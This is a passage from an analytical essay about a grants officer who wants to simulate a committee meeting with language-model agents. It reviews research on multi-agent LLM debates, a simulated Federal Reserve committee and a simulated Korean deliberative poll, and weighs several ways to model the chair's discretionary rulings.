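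The advantage of speaking first may also depend on how the program presents the speeches. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which the agents prepared their views separately and the program then listed them together. The views listed later had more influence.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found that speaking order affected agents' attitudes early in a debate but made little difference by the closing statements. A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all played by the model Llama 3.2, debated subjects such as abortion and gun violence in all six speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and a different model scored the speakers' attitudes from 1 to 7. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three agents leaned further right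 when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did.

If the officer's simulated meeting behaved like this, Hale's choice between two speakers would matter mainly when the debate was short. If a motion to close debate passed after two speeches, the first speaker's influence on the committee would still be strong. But the length of the debate probably isn't the only reason for the difference between the two studies. The political debaters never had to agree on an answer. The Republican agents also tended to move towards the Democrats' positions during a debate, which Bandaru and colleagues attribute to the models' own leanings. If the model's leanings move every agent towards the same position, the order of speakers will stop mattering even if the agents ignore each other's arguments.

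When the program announced closing statements, the agents' final attitudes moved further from their middle-round positions than when the debate stopped without notice. The Republican agent's attitude moved most. A simulated chair who asks for last comments may therefore get a different result from one who simply calls the vote.

### A simulated interest-rate committee

The most detailed simulation of a committee with a chair suggests the opposite. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The committee's twelve voters are seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. The model GPT-4o plays each voter using a biography, recent speeches and the economic data available before the meeting.

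The simulated chair has two roles. As a member, the chair forms an opinion, listens and votes. As the agenda setter, the chair alone proposes the rate that the committee votes on. The officer has the same two things to model in Hale, who can speak and vote in a small committee as well as run it, and Kazinnik and Sinclair can vary one without the other. Their meetings go as follows:

1. The chair describes the decision without revealing a preferred rate.
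2. The members speak in turn about the economy, with junior members first, and adjust their views as they listen.
3. The chair sums up where they agree and disagree.
4. The members say which rates they now favour.
5. The chair proposes one rate, and may revise it if enough members are unhappy.
6. The members vote. If fewer than half dissent, the proposal passes. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts its members' median preferred rate.

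Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the program on all 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, giving it the true starting position each time. Its average error was 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while a typical rate change is 25. Always guessing no change gives an average error of only 12.6 basis points, because the committee usually leaves the rate alone. At the 74 meetings where the rate did change, the simulation's average error was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37 for the no-change guess.

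GPT-4o's training data covered most of these meetings, and when asked directly the model could recall 97 per cent of the decisions. But two results suggest that the simulation wasn't simply reciting them. Its average error was about the same for the 22 meetings after the model's training ended (9.1 basis points) as for the earlier ones (8.2). It also missed badly on some famous occasions, such as March 2020, when it cut the rate to 0.78 per cent while the real committee went almost to zero.

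The test provides much less evidence about the chair. When Kazinnik and Sinclair skipped the discussion and combined the members' initial opinions using a version of Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's voting model, the error was 7.5 basis points, slightly better than with the discussion. They also recalculated all 218 meetings under different voting rules and with more or less power for the chair, and the error stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 basis points. So the historical record supports their account of what the members wanted but is little help in telling one procedure from another. The officer could face the same problem if she tested her simulation on old minutes, because it might predict most of the committee's past grants correctly while being entirely wrong about how Hale runs a meeting.

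In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a commentary on the March draft, the European Central Bank economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) reports that simulated deliberation reduced the error by 29 per cent compared with the voting model. That advantage had gone by the July version, but the discussion still produced agreement. Dissent rose by about 40 per cent without the round on the economy or the chair's opening description.

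### Pressure on the chair

Kazinnik and Sinclair next supposed that the President wanted a rate of 2.625 per cent, one percentage point below the current target, and had secretly pressured the chair. They moved the chair's proposal towards that rate by a quarter, a half, three quarters or the whole distance, and ran each case five times. The committee settled on 3.81 per cent with no pressure and 3.80 per cent when the chair proposed exactly what the President wanted.

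The members voted the proposal down. Eight to eleven of the eleven other members dissented, depending on the pressure, and the rate then went to the median. A public campaign had more effect. When every member knew about the President's demand, the rate was about 10 basis points lower than when only the chair was under pressure, because the members' own preferences had moved.

The chair's failure depends on what happens when a proposal loses. In this simulation, members who reject a bad proposal automatically get the median rate. The grants committee has no such rule. Suppose most of its members want to pay the clinic half but would rather pay in full than pay nothing. If Hale proposes full payment and they reject it, the clinic gets nothing unless someone else gets the floor before the hour is up. The members might well accept full payment to avoid that risk. In Ali and colleagues' model,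 the chair who can choose each proposal gains power in a similar way, because the members worry about what will follow a rejection.

Members also reject a proposal only when it is well outside their range. When the President instead wanted a rate one percentage point higher, while inflation was well above target, the committee adopted 20 to 25 per cent of the proposals that the pressure had changed. A chair with ordinary preferences would rarely propose anything as unwelcome as the President's cut. At the 218 historical meetings, the simulated chair's proposal passed 98 per cent of the time, though the power to propose moved the rate by only about 4 basis points on average.

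### Changing the members and changing the chair

Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that who sits on the committee matters far more than who chairs it. They simulated a period of high inflation and rising unemployment, and replaced four of the twelve members with past officials. The replacements were hawks, who tend to favour higher rates, in one version and doves, who tend to favour lower rates, in the other. After four meetings, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. In separate runs, they replaced Jerome Powell as chair with Kevin Warsh, whom the President had nominated for the post, and hardly anything changed.

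| Change | How the meetings were linked | Effect on the rate, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Four hawks instead of four doves | Four meetings, each starting where the last ended | 168 higher |
| Four hawks instead of four actual members | As above | 110 higher |
| Four doves instead of four actual members | As above | 58 lower |
| Warsh instead of Powell, calm conditions | Every meeting started from March 2026 | 1.6 lower, with a standard error of 2.5 |
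| Warsh instead of Powell, after an oil shock | As above | 2.2 lower, with a standard error of 3.3 |

The runs with new members and the runs testing the chair aren't comparable. The new members' influence could build up over four meetings, but every meeting in the chair runs started from the same point, so a small effect from the chair could not accumulate. The changes also differed in size, since the four new members had four votes and the chair had one.

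The simulated Warsh also favoured almost the same rate as the simulated Powell. In the final version of the program, Warsh favoured 3.64 per cent and Powell 3.62, both close to the middle of the committee. Swapping one chair for another who would make nearly the same proposal is a weak test of whether chairs matter. It is like replacing Hale with someone who also likes to hear from quiet members and concluding that the clinic's money doesn't depend on the chair.

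Warsh behaved differently in an earlier version of the program. His description there said that he was strict about inflation as a matter of doctrine but thought current conditions justified lower rates, and he acted on the second view and sided with the doves. A table in the appendix still has him at 3.38 per cent, while the text around it gives 3.64 and describes the earlier result as an artefact of how the program represented his views. The two ways of modelling him differ by 26 basis points, about the size of a normal rate change.

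Other traces of different results remain. One chart puts the effect of having Warsh as chair during the oil shock at 62 basis points by December, slightly more than the effect of replacing four actual members with doves. A note under one table mentions a gap of the same size that builds up in linked runs, where each meeting starts where the last one ended. These figures probably come from the earlier version, so they aren't good evidence that chairs matter much. But they weaken the claim that the chair's effect is close to zero, because the final version has no linked runs to replace them.

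This casts doubt on the idea that the chair's character can settle what the rules leave open. Warsh has given speeches and written articles for decades, yet two reasonable ways of simulating him from them produced two different chairs. The officer has less evidence about Hale, only her own impression and a colleague's memories.

### Why the interest-rate committee was steadier

Repeated runs of the interest-rate committee gave very similar rates, and the standard errors in the pressure experiment were at most about 4 basis points. When Kazinnik and Sinclair reworded the President's public campaign in two ways, the effect was 10.6 and 12.5 basis points, compared with 9.9 for the original wording. Shimao and colleagues' committees often changed their decisions after rewording that was also meant to be harmless.

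Much of the difference probably comes from what the committees were deciding. An interest rate is a number on a single scale. If a reworded memo makes each member want a rate 2 basis points higher, the median rises by 2 basis points, which hardly matters. When a committee chooses among three separate options, a small shift in the members' views may have no effect or may change which option it chooses.

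Holm-Hadulla makes a related point about the draft. Under Black's median result, a committee that votes on a single number has a stable outcome. Real central banks also decide what to announce about the future and whether to buy bonds, and with several dimensions there may be no stable outcome. Kazinnik and Sinclair's program builds one in twice, because the chair usually proposes something near the median and the committee gets the median if the proposal fails.

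This can't be the whole explanation, because Shimao and colleagues found that the agents' preferences drifted apart as well as their final choices, and preferences can move by small amounts. The interest-rate agents also had detailed biographies, the current rate and two rounds of discussion instead of twenty, which could have helped keep them from drifting apart. No experiment has given the same committee both kinds of question, so nobody knows how much each factor contributed.

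The results are also less steady when the forecast rate has to be turned into a decision. In April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded a forecast of 3.5 per cent for that month's meeting and 3.75 per cent for June's. The real committee left the rate unchanged both times, at a midpoint of 3.625 per cent. Each forecast was only 12.5 basis points out, but the first counted as wrongly predicting a cut and the second a rise.

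If the officer only needs to know how much the committee would have paid the clinic, her simulation has a good chance of being stable. But she has to choose between paying in full, paying half and referring the matter to the finance subcommittee. Referral doesn't fall between the two payments, so her question is closer to the kind that made the other committees unstable.

### A simulated poll and a real one

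In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens studies a question and discusses it before giving its opinion. Organisers surveyed the panel at several stages, so a simulated discussion can be compared with the real one. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 agents from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

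Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0 per cent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the material and 59.2 per cent after a three-day discussion session. Jang and colleagues simulated the public with each of six language models. Depending on the model, 29 to 89 per cent of the agents supported resuming at the start, and 31 to 49 per cent did after the debates. With every model, the simulated public ended up against resuming construction, which the real public supported.

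All six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly. The simulation left out much of what the panel experienced, including expert presentations, questions and moderators. But it was already inaccurate before any debate, because five of the six models got the panel's starting position wrong.

Jang and colleagues also had each agent write its three contributions without seeing the other agents' speeches. The final shares differed by at most 9 percentage points from those in the real debates between agents, so a large part of what looked like persuasion would have happened without any debate. In related experiments on other Korean policy questions, groups mostly ended up close together whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split.

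So if the officer's simulated committee pays the clinic whether Hale recognizes Abbott or Young first, the chair's choice could still matter in the real meeting. If the agents barely respond to each other, the choice of speaker couldn't have made much difference in the simulation, even if it would have been decisive among the real members. Xu and colleagues did find a strong effect of speaking order, so agents do sometimes influence each other. But their agents were answering questions with right answers, where an earlier speaker's reasoning can reveal a mistake, and the clinic question has more in common with the reactors.

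Small choices in the program also affected how readily the agents changed sides. About half switched over three rounds if the program never repeated their starting position, and far fewer did if it restated that position in one line. In the subcommittee's cycle, the result can depend on whether a colleague persuades Fenn, and a programmer who adds a line reminding her of her position may unintentionally settle whether that happens.

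### Choices the program makes for the chair

Most of these simulations have no chair. The researchers instead wrote instructions into the program for matters that a real committee would leave to its chair.

| Study | Main models | Who speaks when | When discussion ends | What the chair does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini | Every agent contributes in each round | After 20 rounds | Synthesises, in committees with roles |
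| Shimao and Khern-am-nuai | Qwen2.5-7B | Agents take turns | After 20 rounds | No chair |
| Xu and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed order | After 4 rounds | No chair |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Llama 3.2 | Fixed order | After 10 rounds and closing statements | No chair |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | GPT-4o | Junior members first | After 2 rounds | Opens, sums up, proposes a rate and votes |
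| Jang and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-6-sol | Random order | After 3 rounds | No chair |

Several of the models are small, and most were well behind the best available by late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. But a newer model doesn't guarantee a better simulation. No model in Jang and colleagues' study, including the main one, GPT-6-sol, reproduced the Korean panel's final opinion.

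Giving every agent a turn removes the chair's power of recognition, whereas in Hale's committee Young may never get to speak. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real meeting. In its simulated town hall, each agent keeps updating its private thoughts and decides whether it wants to speak. If several do, the program can give the floor to the one with the shortest estimated response time. Yang and colleagues report that an agent's private reactions affect whether it wants to speak, but the rule for allocating turns then largely determines who is heard.

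The response times work like the rules in Robert's manual and the US Senate about who rose first, so Abbott could get the floor because of a made-up number unrelated to Abbott.

No agent in these experiments rules on whether an amendment is germane or a motion is dilatory, and members cannot appeal a ruling. In the interest-rate simulation, the rules for adopting a proposal require only a count of the dissents and no interpretation. The good results for that committee are therefore weak evidence about whether a language model would apply a vague standard consistently.

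In a test that gives some reason for concern, Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position on the reactors and changed only the label saying where the argument came from. With all six models, fewer agents switched sides when the label named another participant than when there was no label. With five of the six, fewer also switched when the label named a participant than when it named an expert. When the label said that the agent itself had made the argument in its previous turn, between 81 and 93 per cent of agents switched.

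Those agents were giving opinions, and a chair interpreting a rule might be less easily swayed. But suppose the officer's program asks the simulated Hale to rule on the maternity-ward amendment and includes an argument that the amendment is out of order. His ruling could depend on whether the program attributes that argument to Mills, the foundation's lawyer or Hale himself. The real Hale might also give more weight to the lawyer, but the officer has no evidence that he would do so to the same degree as the model.

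## Ways to specify a simulated chair

The grants officer has to specify in her program how the chair makes the choices that the rules leave open. She has seven main options, most of which suit some kinds of gaps better than others.

| Way of specifying the chair | How it works | Gaps it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed convention | The program applies one stated rule, such as alphabetical order | Delegated choices and silence | Why she should use that rule and not another |
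| Rota or lottery | Members take turns, or the program draws at random | Delegated choices, mainly recognition | Who starts the rota; which result to act on after a lottery |
| Statistical model | The program predicts from the chair's past rulings | Choices the chair has made many times | New kinds of case, and new chairs |
| Language-model portrait | A model answers as the chair, using a written description | All three sorts, on the surface | Whether the real chair would have agreed |
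| Appeal to the members | Simulated members vote on disputed rulings | Vague standards, if a majority is clear | Ties, cycles and choices nobody can appeal |
| Every permissible ruling | The program follows each choice to its end | None, but it shows which gaps matter | Which result to act on |
| Asking the chair or committee | The officer puts the question to real people | Any gap they are willing to settle | Whether they would have said the same in the meeting |

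### A rule in place of the chair

A chair that follows fixed conventions is the easiest to program. If two members raise their hands together, the chair recognizes the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. If it is unclear whether an amendment is in order, the chair allows it. Every run then follows the same path.

Several conventions may be equally easy to defend. Bredereck and colleagues mention some for ordering the votes, such as putting the status quo last, putting the most extreme option first, or following the order in which members submitted the options. In the finance subcommittee's majority cycle, if the chair may choose the order and members vote sincerely, the winner is the option he holds back until the last vote. Putting the status quo last therefore gives the clinic nothing. Putting the two extremes first leaves half payment until last, so the clinic gets half. Under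 the third convention, the last option submitted wins, and which option that is depends on whom the chair recognized.

Alphabetical order is worse. It puts "full" first, "half" second and "nothing" last, so the clinic gets nothing. If the secretary had written "decline" instead of "nothing", half payment would have come last and won. In *Conquering the Multiverse*, a thesis on voting methods, Malanowski (2025) calls treating all the options equally "neutrality" and notes that many ways of breaking ties violate it.

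These objections don't apply to a convention the chair already follows. If Hale breaks ties by something like Speaker Denison's rule, the officer can program that rule without replacing his judgement with hers.

### Turns, lotteries and weighted chances

A rota gives every member a turn, so the chair can't favour anyone. But members who know who comes next can bargain with that in mind, and in some bargaining models the first proposer then takes almost everything. A lottery avoids this because nobody can predict the draw. It also gives several possible results instead of one.

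If the officer knows something about the subcommittee's chair, she can weight the draw by how likely he is to choose each order of votes. In this example, she thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of starting with full against half, a 30 per cent chance of starting with half against nothing, and a 20 per cent chance of starting with full against nothing.

| First vote | Option added last | Chance | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
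|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full v half | Nothing | 0.5 | Nothing | Half |
| Half v nothing | Full | 0.3 | Full | Nothing |
| Full v nothing | Half | 0.2 | Half | Full |

She now has a settled distribution, but the result still depends on how members vote, even with the same chair in both columns. If members vote sincerely, the most likely outcome is that the clinic gets nothing, though it gets some money half the time. If they look ahead, half payment becomes the most likely outcome, and the chance of some money rises to 70 per cent.

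She may be unsure which column applies. If p is the probability that all the members look ahead, the chance of paying nothing is 0.5 − 0.2p and the chance of paying half is 0.2 + 0.3p. Paying half is the most likely outcome when p is above 0.6.

An equal lottery over the three orders avoids this difficulty, but only by favouring no result, which is unhelpful. Each order has a chance of one third, so each payment does too, whether or not members look ahead.

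The officer might instead average the possible payments, weighting each by its chance. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar idea, in which donors who are unsure which moral theory is right give to the charities each theory recommends in proportion to how much they believe it. The clinic would then get 40 per cent of the grant if members vote sincerely and 45 per cent if they look ahead. Those figures are much closer together than the two favourites were. But the subcommittee chose neither figure in any run, and Fenn, who ranks half payment last, would presumably like 40 per cent even less.

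If the officer estimates these chances by running the simulation repeatedly, the number of runs limits her precision. If a result's true share is 50 per cent, the standard error after n independent runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). With 400 runs that is 2.5 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of estimates fall within 5 points of the true share. She would need 1,600 runs to halve that margin.

Running the simulation more times doesn't correct a wrong model of the chair. If the real chair would have held back "nothing" only 20 per cent of the time, a program that does so 50 per cent of the time will still produce a share near 50 per cent after 40,000 runs. That estimate will be wrong by about 30 percentage points, even though its margin of error is only half a point.

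### Fitting a model to past rulings

A statistical model could learn better weights from the chair's past decisions. In the closest test of this idea, *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separated. He chose the subject because the law gives judges wide latitude. The Civil Code lists considerations such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't say how to weigh them. The tests that Speaker Bercow described for selecting amendments leave a similar gap.

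Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and another on rulings from many judges. He measured them by F1 score, which is high when a model identifies most cases with a given outcome and produces few false alarms. The best single-judge models reached 92.85 per cent, against 82.63 for the general model, although the general model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Models trained on one judge also did poorly on other judges' rulings.

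That gives some support to the view that a decision-maker's character fills gaps in a predictable way. However, some of the advantage may come from the local caseload. The child went to live with the father in 29.6 per cent of the rulings from Agen but only 16.3 per cent of those from Paris, so a model of an Agen judge could predict rulings well because it reflects the families there rather than the judge. Similarly, if Young rarely spoke only because she rarely raised her hand, a model of Hale could wrongly attribute how little she spoke to Hale.

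The amount of data matters too. If the general model used nearly all the rulings, the single-judge models had roughly 190 to 950 each. A committee that meets every two months holds 54 meetings in nine years. If Hale recognizes a speaker 20 times at each meeting, he has made more than a thousand such choices, which would be plenty of data if someone had recorded who else wanted to speak. He has probably ruled on germaneness only a few times. Gould, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes the US Congress's parliamentary precedents as a body of common law that settles many questions the rules leave open. A model could learn a good deal about germaneness from those precedents, but much less about recognition, which produces few written rulings.

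Old rulings can also mislead when the chair's circumstances have changed. Madonna, Lynch and Williamson (2019), in *Questions of Order in the U.S. Senate*, estimated the effect of party on procedural decisions separately for the periods before and after the parliamentarian's office was established. The officer would need to divide Hale's rulings in a similar way if the foundation's lawyer had started advising him halfway through his time in the chair. And because Zambrano's patterns didn't transfer between judges, the officer shouldn't expect a model of Hale to work for his successor.

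### A portrait in words

A language-model portrait needs far less data, because the model can combine a short description with what it has learned about people and meetings in general. It can also answer any question, including what to do when a member's telephone line goes dead, so it is the only model of the chair that covers all three sorts of gap. However, its answer doesn't show that Hale had any inclination either way.

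The description also has to cover how the chair runs meetings. For the interest-rate simulation, Kazinnik and Sinclair described Kevin Warsh's way of speaking, his views on inflation and his concerns about the central bank. Their published description has nothing about whom he would call on or how he would treat a doubtful motion. They do write that he "favors rules-based framing over discretion". In context this is about monetary policy, but a model asked to rule on an amendment might apply it to meeting procedure.

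The officer could have the colleague who has watched Hale for nine years describe him as a chair in writing, and then test that description against his rulings. Kazinnik and Sinclair planned, starting with the July 2026 meeting, to freeze each forecast in the week before the decision and store it with a date that others can check. To do the same with Hale's rulings, the officer would have to describe each situation before he ruled and record the model's answer where nobody could revise it.

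A small test would leave her very uncertain. If the portrait got 18 of 20 rulings right, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 68 to 99 per cent.

### Ten rulings in a row

Even if a program predicts each ruling correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it has only about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting every ruling right in an extra hour that contains ten. For the portrait with 18 correct answers out of 20, the ends of the confidence interval put that chance anywhere from 2 to 89 per cent.

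Errors may not be independent. If the program misjudges Hale's mood, it may get several rulings wrong in one meeting and none in the next. The chance of a perfect meeting would then be higher than 35 per cent, but no higher than 90. An early error can also cause later ones, because a wrong ruling may lead the simulated committee to questions the real one would never have faced.

Research on courts suggests that 90 per cent is optimistic for an arbitrary ruling. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an algorithm by Guimera and Sales-Pardo that predicted individual US Supreme Court justices' votes with 83 per cent accuracy. It used the justices' past votes and the other eight votes in the same case, and ignored what the case was about. At that rate, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is about 16 per cent. The officer also rules alone, so there are no other votes to help predict the ruling.

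Ordinary lawsuits are harder to predict. The model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) forecast whether a case would end in a win, a loss or a settlement, using only documents filed beforehand. It was right for about 60 per cent of documents, compared with 45 per cent for always predicting the most common outcome. But when it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right for 95 to 97 per cent of those documents.

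That last result suggests a better way to use an imperfect model. The officer could accept the model's prediction where its confidence is high and run both possibilities where it is low. Suppose eight of the ten rulings were as predictable as those confident forecasts, at 96 per cent each, and the other two could each go either way. She would then run four versions of the meeting, and one of them would match the real sequence of rulings about 72 per cent of the time, assuming independence. She would be less likely to miss what would have happened, but the four versions might give four different answers.

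Kazinnik and Sinclair reset their simulation to the real record before every meeting so that errors would not compound. The officer has no real record to reset to, because the hour she is simulating never took place. Their good results on interest rates therefore don't resolve this worry about accumulating errors.

### Letting the members decide

Appeals reduce the number of rulings the officer has to predict. If five of the seven members believe the maternity-ward amendment is germane, and one of them will appeal, the amendment comes to a vote whatever Hale rules. The officer then needs to model the members' views on what is germane, which may be easier than modelling Hale's.

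This works only when the majority is clear. In a tie, Hale's ruling is upheld, so the result still depends on what he said.

A program could have the members vote on a doubtful point without any ruling from Hale, as senators do on some points of order under Rule XX, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Points of Order in the Senate* (2025). But the committee would still need a rule for ties. And if the program sent every doubtful point to a vote, its committee would dispute more points than most real committees do, since real members accept many rulings they would have voted against.

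Appeals also can't settle the order of votes in the subcommittee's cycle, because a majority would prefer a different order whichever one the chair picked. The members' votes can replace his judgement about what a rule means more easily than they can replace his choice among orders that the rules equally allow.

### Trying every permissible ruling

The officer could run the simulation under every ruling the rules allow and report all the results, which avoids having to predict Hale's choice. This is supervaluation by computer. A claim that holds in every run can be accepted whatever the chair would have done.

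People who study elections use the same idea for ties. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) say the literature is surprisingly vague about how to break ties in voting methods with several rounds. They use parallel-universes tiebreaking, which finds every option that could win under some way of breaking the ties. According to *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018), this makes an election more transparent because people can see everyone who could have won.

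River, the voting method in Malanowski's thesis, considers pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest. It accepts each result unless that would complete a cycle or the losing option has already lost an accepted contest. In the subcommittee, the largest majority prefers half payment to nothing, by 4–1, so River accepts that result first. The other two results, full over half and nothing over full, are tied at 3–2. If River takes full over half first, full payment wins. If it takes nothing over full first, half payment wins. Trying both orders rules out paying nothing but doesn't decide between full and half payment.

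Under the subcommittee's own procedure, any of the three payments can win. The officer could narrow the range by switching to River, but she would then be reporting what the members would have chosen under a method they don't use.

Computing the full range of possible winners can be slow. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) shows that for ranked pairs, an older method related to River, finding the winner is quick once somebody fixes an order for breaking ties. Finding every option that could win under some order is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. Malanowski proves that River doesn't have this problem.

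Bredereck and colleagues study parliamentary procedures in which checking whether an option can win becomes NP-hard if the members' rankings are incomplete. The officer's information about those rankings is surely incomplete, but this hardly matters with only three options, because a computer can check every case.

The number of paths is a bigger problem for her. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 paths. If she runs each path 20 times because the simulated members are unstable, she has to simulate 20,480 meetings. She also has to decide what counts as permissible. A doubtful ruling on germaneness belongs in the range only if a reasonable chair could make it, and "reasonable" is another vague standard.

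### A dilemma and two replies

Keeping Hale's discretion in the simulation may leave the officer with several answers. Replacing it with a convention gives her one answer, but the committee never adopted that convention, and she held the procedures fixed because they belonged to the committee and not to her. An accurate model of Hale helps where his habits are strong, but it doesn't settle the choice where he is evenly balanced between Abbott and Young.

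She might reply that by letting Hale choose the speaker, the members accepted in advance any choice he made within the rules. Any choice the rules permit would then follow the committee's procedures, including one that a program made at random.

This is partly right. If Hale had recognized Abbott and the committee had paid the clinic, nobody could have called the payment invalid on the ground that he might have recognized Young instead. The range therefore shows what the committee could properly have decided, but the officer asked what it would have decided, and the range may include valid paths that Hale would never have taken.

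The members also gave the choice to a person, not to any procedure that might replace him. On H. L. A. Hart's account of discretion, that person should have reasons that others could accept, and a random number generator has none. Some bodies also limit who may stand in for the chair. Under Rule I in the *United States Senate Manual, 118th Congress*, a senator who is presiding by agreement may name another to take over, but not beyond an adjournment unless every senator consents. Because this rule limits even how long a colleague may preside, it is poor evidence that the members would accept a program as chair.

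Another reply is that only rulings that change the result matter, which removes much of the difficulty. If the subcommittee has a Condorcet winner, the officer doesn't need to know the order of votes. If she predicts each ruling with 90 per cent accuracy, she has a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten rulings in the extra hour right. If only two of them could change the decision, she has an 81 per cent chance of getting both right.

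To use this reply, she has to find the rulings that matter, and testing them one at a time can miss those that change the outcome only in combination. Suppose it is unclear whether a special rule lets members of the grants committee move to close debate. In her first run, Hale rules that it doesn't and recognizes Young first, and the committee refers the clinic question. If she changes only the ruling, Young still speaks first and the committee still refers the question. If she changes only the order of speakers, Abbott's motion to close debate is out of order, Young gets her turn, and the outcome is the same. But if Hale allows the motion and recognizes Abbott first, five members vote to close debate and four vote to pay.

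She is also more likely to run a simulation when the decision is close. If six members obviously wanted to pay the clinic, she would pay it without a simulation. So rulings probably matter more often in the cases she simulates than in the committee's ordinary business. The reply can show that a particular answer is settled, but not that most of the answers she wants will be.

### A parliament designed around a lottery

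The choice between openness and an invented rule is less troubling when there is no existing committee to be faithful to. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes an imaginary parliament for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

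Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Under ordinary voting, 51 of 100 delegates representing one theory could ignore the rest. With a lottery, even a small group can affect the outcome, so the larger groups have a reason to offer it a compromise. In their example, a diner called Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The largest group, with 40 of the 100 delegates, prefers the pie. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly opposes.

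A lottery could also select something that almost everyone rejects. Under the proposal, the delegates therefore bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, although the option with the most votes wins. Real delegates would eventually notice the deception, but the designer can keep imaginary ones unaware of it indefinitely.

Here the randomness serves to change how the delegates bargain, and the final decision doesn't depend on a draw. In the officer's simulation, a lottery would only stand in for a choice she couldn't predict.

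The design still leaves open some decisions that a chair would normally make. If the subcommittee's members used it and each voted for her favourite, full payment and half payment would get two votes each and paying nothing would get one. The lottery would give these options chances of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, but if the most votes won, the first two would tie. Bargaining might break the tie, though the proposal doesn't specify who makes the first offer or when bargaining stops. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to "common-sense" and acknowledge that this isn't a complete formal specification.

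They also recognise that majority cycles can make their parliament's choices inconsistent from one decision to the next. Considering all of a person's decisions together would avoid this, but they admit this could be too complex to offer practical guidance.

The officer can't simply reuse the deception. Mills and Abbott know that four votes beat three in their committee. If the program told the simulated Mills and Abbott that a lottery would decide, they might offer concessions that the real members would never consider.

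### Asking Hale or the committee

The officer could email Hale and ask which member he would have called on. Because the choice was his, his answer would have more authority than any model's. But he might answer knowing that Abbott's motion leads to payment on Friday and Young's to a delay, whereas in the meeting he might not have known what either member wanted. To avoid this, she could leave out the names and consequences and tell him only whether each member had already spoken and for how long.

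Hale's answer might still be wrong. The Commons clerks gave Peter Bone confident advice the night before Bercow ruled the other way, and Hale could change his mind about the maternity-ward amendment after hearing someone argue for it. And if he had no preference, he is making the choice now, in his email, instead of reporting what he would have chosen then.

Asking all seven members together is better still, if she can get them on a conference call before Friday. If the committee's rules allow it to meet by phone, the members can make the decision on the call and she no longer needs a simulation.

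When she can't reach them in time, she could prepare for the next gap by asking the committee to adopt a rule for simulations. The rule might require staff to assume that the chair calls on whoever has spoken least and that doubtful amendments are in order. If the results still differ, it might require staff to pay one month's grant and wait for the next meeting. Those assumptions would be part of the committee's procedures, and members might agree on them more easily before they know whose grant is at stake. They would still have to decide whether "spoken least" means the fewest speeches or the fewest minutes.
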